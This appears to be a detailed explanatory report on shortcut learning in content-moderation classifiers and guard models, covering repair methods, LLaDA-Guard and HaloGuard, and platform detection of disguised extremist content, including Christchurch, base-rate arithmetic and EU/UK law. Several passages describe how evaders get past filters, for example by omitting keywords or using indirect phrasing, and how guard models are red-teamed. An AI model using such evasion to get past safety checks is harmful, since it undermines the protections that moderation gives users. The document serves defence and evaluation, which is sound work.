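choose θ to minimise the largest value, over all groups *g*, of the average loss on group *g*

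Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and a group is a combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land. In practice, the training procedure assigns each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high loss.

In the two-feature example, the keyword matches the label in 95% of posts and the content in 85%, so ordinary training gives the keyword a weight of 2.94 and the content a weight of 1.73. The average cross-entropy loss is then 0.05 on posts where the keyword points to the right label and 1.95 on posts where it misleads. A positive keyword weight raises the loss on the misleading posts, and a negative one raises it on the others, so Group DRO sets the weight to zero. This gives every group a loss of 0.42, well below the previous worst of 1.95, but triples the average loss over all posts, which was 0.14.

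Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also stops working if the network memorises the training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is little left to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong regularisation, which limits memorisation.

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't need group labels for the training examples. Developers first train an ordinary classifier briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second classifier in which each of those errors counts λ times:

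minimise λ × (total loss on the first classifier's errors) + (total loss on all other examples)

In the two-feature example, the first classifier follows the keyword, so it misclassifies the 50 posts in 1,000 where the keyword points to the wrong label. Counting each of these 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 950, so the keyword no longer predicts the label. However, JTT also gives more weight to mislabelled posts, because they look like errors. This matters in moderation, where annotators often disagree.

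Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), starts from the idea that a network may have learned the intended features and merely weighted them badly. Developers freeze everything except the last layer and refit that layer on data in which all groups are the same size:

choose last-layer weights *w* to minimise (average loss on the balanced data) + (a penalty on large *w*)

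Retraining only the last layer takes little compute, since it amounts to fitting a logistic regression. But it can't help if the frozen layers never extracted the relevant content.

These methods help much less when nobody knows the cue. In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared several of them without using any information about the cue, even to choose settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 32.2% with ordinary training, 32.9% with JTT and 31.6% with a version of DFR that balanced only the labels. On CelebA, that version of DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%, probably because the blond hair label is rare there, while JTT lowered it to 42.1%.

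### One set of cues, several repairs

*UNMASK* finds cues by having a language model write them as code, then uses the same code to create groups for retraining. For each cue that passed its tests, the code split the training data by label and by whether the cue was present. The researchers then cut these groups to equal size and pooled them.

Researchers tried several training methods to reduce reliance on shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa. One method, product of experts, trains the main classifier alongside a small model that sees only the shortcut cues. Training combines the two models' predictions, so the main classifier gains little from learning what the cues already explain. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

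| Repair | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| DFR, last layer only | 71.8% | 72.1% | No gain | No gain |
| DFR, whole network | 67.0% | 71.8% | 56.8% | 76.7% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| Product of experts, with reweighting | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
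| JTT | Not tested | Not tested | 58.2% | 72.5% |

On CivilComments, refitting the last layer worked best. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic cues seem to work about as well, although the two figures come from separate experiments. Six of the ten cues contained names of groups that the benchmark uses to define its worst group, which probably helped.

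The same repair, training a new last layer on top of BERT's frozen layers, failed on inference. BERT lost 3.4 points on ordinary MNLI pairs, and its accuracy on the hardest combination of label and negation fell from 62.1% to 37.9%, though that combination has only 87 test pairs. According to *UNMASK*, a new last layer can't reweight the inference cues because they are grammatical patterns spread across all three labels, whereas BERT's frozen layers already separate toxic from harmless comments well.

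Product of experts with reweighting did best on HANS, but BERT trained this way still relied heavily on shortcuts. Its accuracy was 55.5% on pairs with misleading word overlap, 34.7% on misleading constituents and 19.3% on misleading subsequences, where guessing would score 50%. The word-overlap accuracy varied widely between training runs. BERT scored 100% when McCoy and colleagues instead added HANS-style pairs to its training data.

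A repair can also reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. Using product of experts as the repair throughout, the researchers compared *UNMASK*'s cues with three simpler lists, such as the ten single words most strongly linked to toxicity. For each of eight groups of people, BERT with *UNMASK*'s cues was more accurate than the average for the other lists on harmless comments mentioning the group (by up to 6.1 points), but less accurate on toxic ones (by up to 5.9 points). Its average accuracy over all 16 combinations of group and comment type was 77.6%, almost the same as with ordinary training (77.7%).

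With this choice of cues, the classifier wrongly flagged fewer comments that mention a group but missed more abuse that mentions the same group. The effect resembles raising the decision threshold for comments that name a group. A platform that mainly wants to stop wrongful removals might accept that. But after ordinary training, BERT did worst on toxic comments mentioning Christians, so missed abuse was already a serious problem.

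The best list of cues also depended on the repair method. With DFR, *UNMASK*'s cues beat the best of the simpler lists by 3.7 points of worst-group accuracy. With product of experts, they scored 3.4 points lower than the list of single words, all of which were insults.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Developers can also train the classifier on the counterfactual pairs that auditors use, which include posts where the keyword doesn't lead to the right answer.

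In the two-feature example, 475 of 500 harmful posts and 25 of 500 harmless ones contain the keyword. Suppose the developer writes a counterpart for every post, with the opposite label but with the keyword present only if the original contains it. The keyword now appears in half of the 1,000 harmful posts and half of the 1,000 harmless ones, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The classifier then uses only the content and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the keyword still correlates with the label.

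The repaired classifier loses the 95% accuracy the old one had on posts like the original ones. The repair improves accuracy only if the keyword comes to match the label less than 85% of the time, which is likely on a platform where people have learned to avoid the keyword.

Pairs have to go in both directions. A developer who worries mainly about false positives might write harmless counterparts to the harmful posts and stop there:

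| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword present | 475 | 500 |
| Keyword absent | 25 | 500 |

The presence of the keyword is now almost no evidence either way, but its absence is still strong evidence that a post is harmless. A classifier trained on these posts judges a post by its content when the keyword is present and passes everything else. It flags 15% of the harmless posts that contain the keyword, down from 100%, but anyone can still get every harmful post through by leaving the keyword out.

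*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model from July 2026 that uses pairs on a large scale. Its developers, at the company Astroware AI, wrote a policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories, and generated about 1.26 million training prompts from it. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless prompts on the same topic, with similar alarming vocabulary but a different intent. The harmless prompts have settings such as education, journalism or defensive security. The developers also included both harmful and harmless prompts in each of 46 languages, so that the guard wouldn't treat a language as a sign of harm.

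In the company's own tests, the smaller of its two models (0.8 billion parameters) had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model (4 billion parameters) had an F1 of 92.0 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. The company says most of the apparent misses are mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. These scores don't show how much the pairs contributed, because the systems being compared also differ in their policies and training data.

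The design leaves two possible shortcuts. First, the training data includes ordinary harmless prompts as well as the paired ones. These presumably contain few alarming words, so a guard could still learn to treat the absence of such words as a sign of harmlessness. The developers added altered versions of harmful prompts, which may reduce this problem. Second, the harmless prompts may differ from the harmful ones in more than intent, and a guard might learn to trust any request with an educational or journalistic setting.

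Earlier research on pairs gives reason for caution. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a 2020 experiment in which classifiers trained on original documents failed on edited versions with the opposite label, and classifiers trained only on the edited versions failed on the originals. *UNMASK* cites a later finding that the benefit depends on which edits people make. It keeps its own rewritten examples out of the training data, partly because rewriting can add new artefacts. The BERT model trained with added HANS-style pairs, for example, learned a new shortcut about passive sentences.

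### Which label better explains the text?

Most classifiers estimate p(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label *y* given an input *x*. A generative classifier estimates p(*x* | *y*), the probability of the input given each label, and then compares the labels. For moderation, the score is:

score = log p(*x* | unsafe) − log p(*x* | safe)

A positive score means the text is more typical of unsafe content than of safe content. When the two labels aren't equally common, the developer adds the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies to the score.

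A generative model has to predict every word of a post, so it keeps learning from the rest of the text after it has learned the keyword. This should make it less prone to gradient starvation.

A model trained this way can still rely on the keyword. In the two-feature example, an exact generative model would give the keyword and the content the same weights as ordinary training does, so it would make the same decisions. Modelling the whole text helps if it leads the classifier to learn more content features. As the earlier calculation showed, two independent content features outweigh the keyword when they agree.

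Li and colleagues tested this on five datasets, using an image generator for pictures and a small language model for text. They trained all the classifiers from scratch and gave them no information about the cues. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides and tests classifiers on a hospital that doesn't appear in the training data. FMoW contains satellite images and tests classifiers on later years and on the worst-performing region.

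| Dataset | Ordinary, similar data | Generative, similar data | Ordinary, worst group or shifted test | Generative, worst group or shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The image results are impressive, especially on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the only text dataset and the one closest to moderation, the generative classifier gained 8 points on the worst group but lost 11 on ordinary comments. *UNMASK*'s repaired BERT did better on both measures, with 71.8% and 91.0%, although it started from a pretrained model and used a list of cues.

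Another experiment on CivilComments gives good evidence that the objective caused the improvement. Li and colleagues trained the same language model, at the same size, with three different objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model predicted only the label, 35.4% when it also predicted the text but without seeing the label first, and 61.4% when it predicted the text given the label. They also measured how strongly each example changed the model as training went on. In the ordinary classifier, examples that fitted the cue soon had almost no effect, as gradient starvation would predict, but in the generative classifier they kept their effect throughout.

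Generative classifiers don't always outperform discriminative ones. Li and colleagues also ran a simulation with a cue that was right 90% of the time, a core feature, and about a thousand noise features. When the core feature was almost perfectly reliable, a simple generative method ignored the cue after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the core feature was noisier, though still right about 95% of the time by itself, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and rare examples. This suggests generative classifiers could do poorly in moderation, where a keyword is easy to detect but a post's meaning is often ambiguous.

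The amount of computation is another obstacle. The image classifiers compared 100 noisy copies of each picture under each label, so a two-label decision took 200 passes through the network. Li and colleagues say this much computation is currently impractical. Their text classifier needs only one pass per label.

### LLaDA-Guard

Lek and colleagues applied the generative approach to a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, in September 2026. They used 40,000 labelled examples to adapt LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

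To judge a chatbot's answer, LLaDA-Guard hides 15% of the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates how probable the hidden tokens are if the answer is safe and if it is unsafe. For an answer of 100 tokens with 15 hidden, it multiplies the hidden tokens' total log-probability by 100/15 to estimate the total for the whole answer. It does this for three random selections of tokens and averages the results.

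Three selections under two labels require six passes through the model, while a guard that outputs a verdict directly can need only one. If the selections are independent, together they hide only about 39% of the tokens. The other tokens affect the score only as context for predicting the hidden ones.

LLaDA-Guard isn't purely generative, because its training objective combines two terms:

loss = (cross-entropy of the score against the true label) + λ × (−log p(*x* | true label))

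Like ordinary training, the cross-entropy term rewards the model for using any difference between safe and unsafe text, and it shrinks once a few words are enough to tell them apart. Only the λ term rewards the model for accounting for the rest of the text, so the argument for generative training applies mainly to that term.

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard had nearly the same average F1 on six mixed test sets (84.9 and 84.8), but LLaDA-Guard flagged only 12.1% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, about half WildGuard's share and well below Qwen3Guard's. In the test with identical safe answers, attaching an unsafe prompt raised the share of answers LLaDA-Guard flagged by 6 percentage points, far less than for WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than that of any other guard tested.

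The models in these comparisons were trained on different data. To isolate the scoring method, Lek and colleagues had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly, with the same weights. Scoring the text instead gave a higher F1 on all five of their test sets, by about 4 points on average. The comparison probably favours text scoring, because the weights were trained for it. A fairer test would be to train a second copy of LLaDA on the same 40,000 examples to predict verdicts.

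### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Real datasets usually contain several cues, and correcting for only one may make a classifier rely more on the others. In the image experiments in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), methods that reduced reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. Similarly, when Scimeca and colleagues left out the cue their networks relied on most, the networks used the next one instead.

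Suppose the two-feature example has a third feature, the post's format, which matches the label 90% of the time, independently of the keyword and the content. Its weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. No feature outweighs the other two together, so the classifier predicts the label indicated by at least two of them. If a developer balances only the keyword, the format outweighs the content and determines every prediction.

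| Training data | Accuracy on similar posts | Accuracy if the keyword becomes uninformative | Accuracy if the format becomes uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword balanced | 90.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Keyword and format balanced | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Balancing the keyword improves the score by 2.5 points when the keyword cue fails, but lowers it by 40 points when the format cue fails. A developer who tested only posts without the keyword would see the improvement but not the loss. It therefore makes sense to rerun the audit after a repair for all suspected cues, including those that seemed harmless before.

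Balancing every cue at once is difficult because each added cue multiplies the number of groups. With two labels and ten cues that are each present or absent, there are 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, and many will have no examples. *UNMASK* avoids this by balancing each cue separately and pooling the results, but that doesn't balance every combination of cues.

### Cues that nobody has named

Developers have to define the groups for group DRO and decide what to vary in counterfactual pairs. A developer who doesn't know that a classifier relies on the style of one forum has no reason to balance that style. JTT and generative classifiers don't require a list of cues, but the experiments with JTT show that such a fix can be weak.

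*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) proposes a correction that works without retraining the model or knowing the cue in advance. The researchers asked language models whether hospital notes showed that a patient had a given disease. With Llama 3.1 8B, changing a single gender word altered the answer about hypertension in 53.5% of cases, although gender was irrelevant to the question.

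One method compares the answer a model favours at an early layer with the answer it favours at the last layer. If the two match and the preference has clearly grown between the layers, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If they match but the preference has barely grown, it may push the output away from that answer. If they differ, it leaves the output unchanged.

Across 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Changing the gender word still altered 38.0% of the answers about hypertension, so the method reduced reliance on the shortcut without eliminating it. Instructing the model to rely on clinical findings did more harm than good. The evidence is limited to medical and biomedical text and to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the method might work differently on disguised posts.

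### Robustness to a known cue is not robustness to an adversary

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across a fixed list of groups, but people trying to evade a filter can exploit features that the list doesn't cover. In the two-feature example, once the keyword is balanced, the classifier catches 85% of harmful posts whether or not they contain it. The remaining 15% may share another feature, such as a kind of indirect phrasing that the classifier often misclassifies. If people notice which posts stay up and start using that phrasing in all their harmful posts, recall can fall towards zero again, even though the keyword repair still works.

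Li and colleagues cite research showing that robustness to adversarial examples did not carry over to ordinary shifts in the data. This is a reason to test the two kinds of robustness separately, though it doesn't prove that robustness to shifts fails against adversaries. The results for *UNMASK*, generative classifiers and LLaDA-Guard all come from test sets fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to get around the repaired models.

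*HaloGuard 1.0* describes ongoing red-teaming, in which simulated attacks supply new examples for training the guard. To measure the benefit of this, a developer would have to let the testers see the retrained guard's decisions and adapt to them, then calculate recall on the new attacks they produce. Recall on the attacks already used for training would mostly show that the guard had learned those attacks.

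## How do platforms detect disguised extremist content, and at what cost?

Large platforms combine several kinds of detection, so a disguise that gets a post past one classifier may still fail. They compare uploads with known extremist material, run classifiers on new material, look for suspicious patterns in accounts and their connections, and ask human moderators to judge doubtful cases. But extremist posts are rare, so even an accurate system can flag many more harmless posts than harmful ones.

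### Matching known material

When a moderator confirms that a picture or video is extremist, the platform can store the file's hash, a short string of data calculated from it. The platform then hashes each new upload and checks for a match. Platforms can share hashes without sharing users' personal data, and members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, keep a joint database of them.

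A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. Even a small change to the file gives a completely different hash, so false matches are very unlikely but altered copies get through. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells explain in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* that platforms therefore generally prefer perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture or video changes slightly.

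A perceptual hash might consist of 256 zeros and ones. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places if their digits matched only by chance, while a picture and a slightly altered copy might differ in 10. The platform sets how many differences still count as a match, for example 30. A higher limit catches copies that have been altered more, but also more harmless pictures that look similar. Setting a classifier's decision threshold involves the same trade-off. Perceptual hashing also depends on surface form, because it compares how files look, not what they mean.

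Perceptual hashes also leak some information about the original picture, and someone could get a harmless image blocked by planting a picture with the same hash in the database. Both kinds of matching ignore context, so a clip has the same hash in a propaganda post and in a lecture about propaganda.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast it live on Facebook. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. About 300,000 copies, or a fifth of those it found, got past the upload check.

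The true share was higher if some copies were never detected. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* cites a later Facebook figure of 4.5 million removals, though that covers all content related to the attack.

*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) attributes Facebook's misses to the many different versions of the video. The company had found more than 800 that were visually distinct. Some people had edited the video deliberately to defeat detection, but many others had altered it unintentionally while copying and sharing it, so an altered copy is weak evidence of intent to evade moderation. Facebook also began matching soundtracks to find copies whose picture had changed too much to match, and shared the versions it found through GIFCT's database. With 1.5 million copies of roughly 800 versions, each version had almost 1,900 copies on average, so adding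 one more hash could block many uploads.

Facebook banned the video in every context, including news segments and posts meant to raise awareness. This made the video much easier to moderate, because a match was enough to label a post as a violation. But it also meant removing posts from people who had shared the video to condemn the attack.

Matching couldn't have stopped the original broadcast, because the video was new. Facebook's classifiers didn't flag it either, which Rosen attributed to a lack of similar training examples. He also warned that a classifier that flagged thousands of video-game streams could cause reviewers to miss a real attack.

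No user reported the video while it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook didn't fast-track that report, because for recently ended broadcasts it fast-tracked only reports of suicide. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

### Detecting new material

Platforms can set more than one threshold for a classifier. Facebook had a tool that scored posts by how likely they were to support ISIS or al-Qaeda. It automatically removed posts with very high scores and sent other high-scoring posts to moderators for priority review.

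The way researchers collect training data for such classifiers can create shortcuts. If they search for particular extremist terms, those terms will be unusually common among their harmful examples. If they collect everything posted by openly extremist accounts, they have to find and remove the harmless posts, or the classifier will learn to treat those as extremist.

Cues can also change meaning over time. Macdonald and colleagues describe how a classifier might learn to associate a place name with support for the group that controls the place. After the group loses control, the same name may appear mostly in posts by the group's opponents.

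Platforms can also look at the account instead of the post. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, in *Using AI to monitor the internet for terror content is inescapable*, list signals such as the account's age, an abnormal number of posts and the use of unrelated hashtags. This approach works much like spam detection, and disguising a message doesn't affect these signals. McDonald (2022), in *Extremists are Seeping Back into the Mainstream*, suggests that mutual connections can help identify clusters of pro-ISIS accounts. But researchers and journalists may follow the same accounts, so a connection alone is weak evidence.

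### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1,000 are extremist. Its classifier catches 90% of the extremist posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 900 extremist posts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the posts it flags are extremist, even though it labels 99.9% of all posts correctly, because extremist posts are such a small share of the total (a low base rate).

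Now suppose more extremists disguise their posts and recall falls to 60%. The platform lowers the threshold until recall returns to 90%, which raises the false-positive rate to 0.5%. The last row of the table assumes that a moderator spends one minute on each flagged post.

| | Before disguise | After disguise, same threshold | After disguise, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist posts flagged | 900 | 600 | 900 |
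| Harmless posts flagged | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | About 50,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Review time per day | 182 hours | 177 hours | 848 hours |

The lower threshold catches 300 more extremist posts and flags about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 133 for each extra extremist post.

A developer could easily miss this drawback in testing. If half the test posts were extremist, lowering the threshold would reduce the share of flags that were correct only from 99.8% to 99.4%.

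Account signals can help moderators decide which flagged posts to review first. Suppose that half of the extremist posts, but only 5% of the harmless ones, come from accounts with close links to known extremists. If the links are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, 450 of the 900 extremist posts flagged at the original threshold come from such accounts, along with about 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Moderators who started with these 950 posts would find that 47% were extremist. Removing only the flagged posts with such links would be a poor alternative, because recall would fall to 45%.

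The two signals are often wrong about the same accounts. For example, a journalist who covers an extremist group is likely to use its vocabulary and follow its members.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

The false-positive rate of 0.1% is an average, and the mistakes may be concentrated among people who write about extremism. Suppose 100,000 of the harmless posts report on or condemn extremism, and these posts account for half of the 10,000 mistakes. The false-positive rate for these posts is then 5%, about a hundred times the rate for other harmless posts.

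Platforms risk mistakenly removing counter-speech, which often quotes the message it opposes, and documentation of war crimes, which may show the same violence as propaganda. Macdonald and colleagues report that Syrian activists campaigned against Facebook's removal of accounts and pages that had documented war crimes since 2011. In 2020, Facebook disabled the accounts of more than 60 Tunisian activists, journalists and musicians.

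In May 2021, Facebook deleted posts reporting that Israeli forces had stormed the Al-Aqsa Mosque, because the hashtag #AlAqsa was on a block list. A single word decided the label, which is the simplest form of shortcut. A human rights review of Meta the following year suggested, as possible contributing causes, that Arabic classifiers made more mistakes on Palestinian Arabic and that some posts went to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect.

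According to Facebook documents leaked in 2021, 77% of the Arabic-language content that the company removed for promoting terrorism was removed by mistake. The figure shows how often these removals harmed Arabic speakers, but it doesn't prove that Facebook's Arabic classifiers were worse than its English ones, because the share of wrongful removals also depends on how common terrorist content is in each language.

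Poor language coverage can also leave harmful posts online. Macdonald and colleagues link failures to remove hate speech in Ethiopia and Romania to violence. Changing the threshold can't solve both problems, so platforms need better training data and more reviewers who know the language.

### Propaganda with a news logo

Some ISIS supporters have put news organisations' logos on propaganda videos, as McDonald describes. If a classifier has learned to treat such logos as a sign of journalism, it may pass these videos. Developers could retrain it to flag extremist footage whatever logo appears on it, but it might then also flag genuine news reports, which often include short clips of the same footage.

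Suppose 1,000 videos combine extremist footage with a news logo, and 50 are propaganda while the other 950 are news reports. A classifier that relies only on these two features has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it either misses all 50 propaganda videos or flags them along with the 950 news reports.

To tell the videos apart, the platform needs other evidence, such as whether the news organisation itself published the video. Relying on such evidence helps established outlets more than freelance journalists or eyewitnesses, who may have nobody to confirm that their footage is genuine reporting.

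### Language models as reviewers

A language model can apply a policy written in ordinary language, so a platform can change its rules without collecting thousands of new training examples. The model can also use context, such as whether someone is quoting a slogan to criticise it. The main obstacles are the cost of running a large model on every post and the number of mistakes it makes.

Becker and colleagues' 2026 test on hate speech gives a rough idea of the error rates. GPT-5-mini caught 91.8% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 18% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 1.8 million of the 10 million posts in the example, and only 918 of the flagged posts would be extremist.

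The model would be more useful as a second check on posts the classifier has already flagged. The next table applies the same rates to those posts.

| | Extremist posts still flagged | Harmless posts still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, before disguise | 826 | About 1,800 | 31% |
| Lower threshold, after disguise | 826 | About 9,000 | 8% |

With the lower threshold, the second check brings the share of flags that are correct back to about 8%, where it was before the disguises, but it misses 74 of the 900 extremist posts. The model also runs on about 51,000 posts a day instead of 10 million.

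These figures are probably too optimistic because they treat the two systems' mistakes as unrelated. The harmless posts that a classifier flags tend to resemble extremist ones, so a language model would probably misjudge more than 18% of them. The test also used hateful texts written by older language models, not extremist posts from a live platform.

Language models also miss much disguised content. Qu and colleagues found this in 2025 with hateful messages hidden in pictures, as did Firoozfar and colleagues in 2026 with coded expressions. More detailed instructions don't always help. In Chance and Chang's 2026 audit, models repeated the vocabulary of added definitions whichever label they chose, so a fluent explanation that cites the policy is poor evidence that the model applied it correctly.

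### Human moderators

Human moderators can judge intention and local context better than classifiers can, but only if they know the language and the subject. In the Dutch study, even trained reviewers disagreed about implicit extremism. The 848 hours of daily review in the example would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

Moderation also harms the people who do it. Many platforms outsource it to companies whose staff report serious mental health problems and little support. Macdonald and colleagues suggest using AI to blur parts of an image, or to answer questions about it, so that moderators don't have to look at it directly. Van Ginkel and colleagues describe concerns that large technology companies are investing in automated detection while cutting their moderation teams.

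Users need a way to appeal against mistakes. Civil society groups and academics developed the Santa Clara Principles, which 12 large companies endorsed. The principles call for platforms to give a reason for each removal and to have someone who was not involved in the original decision review any appeal.

Appeals can also improve the training data. Facebook trained its classifiers partly on text it had removed for promoting terrorism. If wrongful removals stay in such data, a classifier can learn to repeat them.

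### Legal duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority, however long the content has been online.

The regulation covers content that incites, solicits or threatens a terrorist offence, gives instructions for one, or solicits people to take part in a terrorist group. It excludes material shared publicly for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism. The same clip can therefore be illegal in one post and lawful in another, depending on why someone posted it. Neither a hash nor a classifier that receives only the clip can distinguish the two posts.

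The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their moderation rules and report each year on how they apply them, including their use of automated tools. Very large platforms must also undergo annual independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes terrorism content "priority illegal content". Section 10 requires services to take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering it and to minimise how long it stays up. In its *Statement* of 16 November 2026, Ofcom, the online safety regulator, recommended that service providers use hash matching to detect terrorism content. This recommendation still has to go through Parliament. In spring 2027, Ofcom plans to consult on technology for detecting a wider range of harms.

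Ofcom can also require a service to use accredited technology against terrorism content. The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September, and Ofcom must now arrange a process for accrediting tools that meet them. During an earlier consultation, one respondent told Ofcom that terrorism content is especially hard to identify, partly because it lacks standard definitions and hash databases. Even a tool that meets a strict accuracy standard can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if extremist posts are rare enough.

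In July 2026, Ofcom proposed extra protection for journalism on the largest services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X. A platform would usually have to notify a recognised news publisher and let it respond before acting against its content. Journalistic content would also get a faster complaints process. These rules could help with the news-logo problem, because platforms would have to identify the publisher instead of relying on the logo. Ofcom expects to publish its final decisions by mid-2027.

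### What the published figures measure

Platforms often publicise how much extremist content they find before any user reports it. According to Macdonald and colleagues in 2023, Facebook's figure for content promoting terrorism was roughly 98%, and YouTube's and X's figures were above 90%. These percentages cover only content that the platform acted on, so they don't measure recall. If a platform removed 100 extremist posts, 98 of which its own tools had found, and missed another 900, its published figure would be 98% while its recall was 10%. The figure would still be 98% if half of the 100 removals were mistakes.

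Speed is another common measure. In May 2026, Ofcom accepted a commitment from X to review UK users' reports of illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X will send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. Meeting these targets would show that X reviews reports promptly, but not that its decisions are right.

The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Readers can interpret an error rate only if the platform explains how it calculated it. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, receives 1,000 appeals and restores 300 posts. It could report an error rate of 30% of appeals or 3% of removals, and both could be misleading because many people whose posts it wrongly removed may not have appealed. The UK's largest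 services must publish their first transparency reports in 2027.

Independent reviewers could better estimate wrongful removals by checking a random sample of removed posts. Missed posts are much harder to count. In the example, 100 extremist posts remain among the almost 10 million that the classifier passed, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about one of them. Reviewers could concentrate on posts that scored just below the threshold, but they would then overlook the best-disguised posts, which have low scores.
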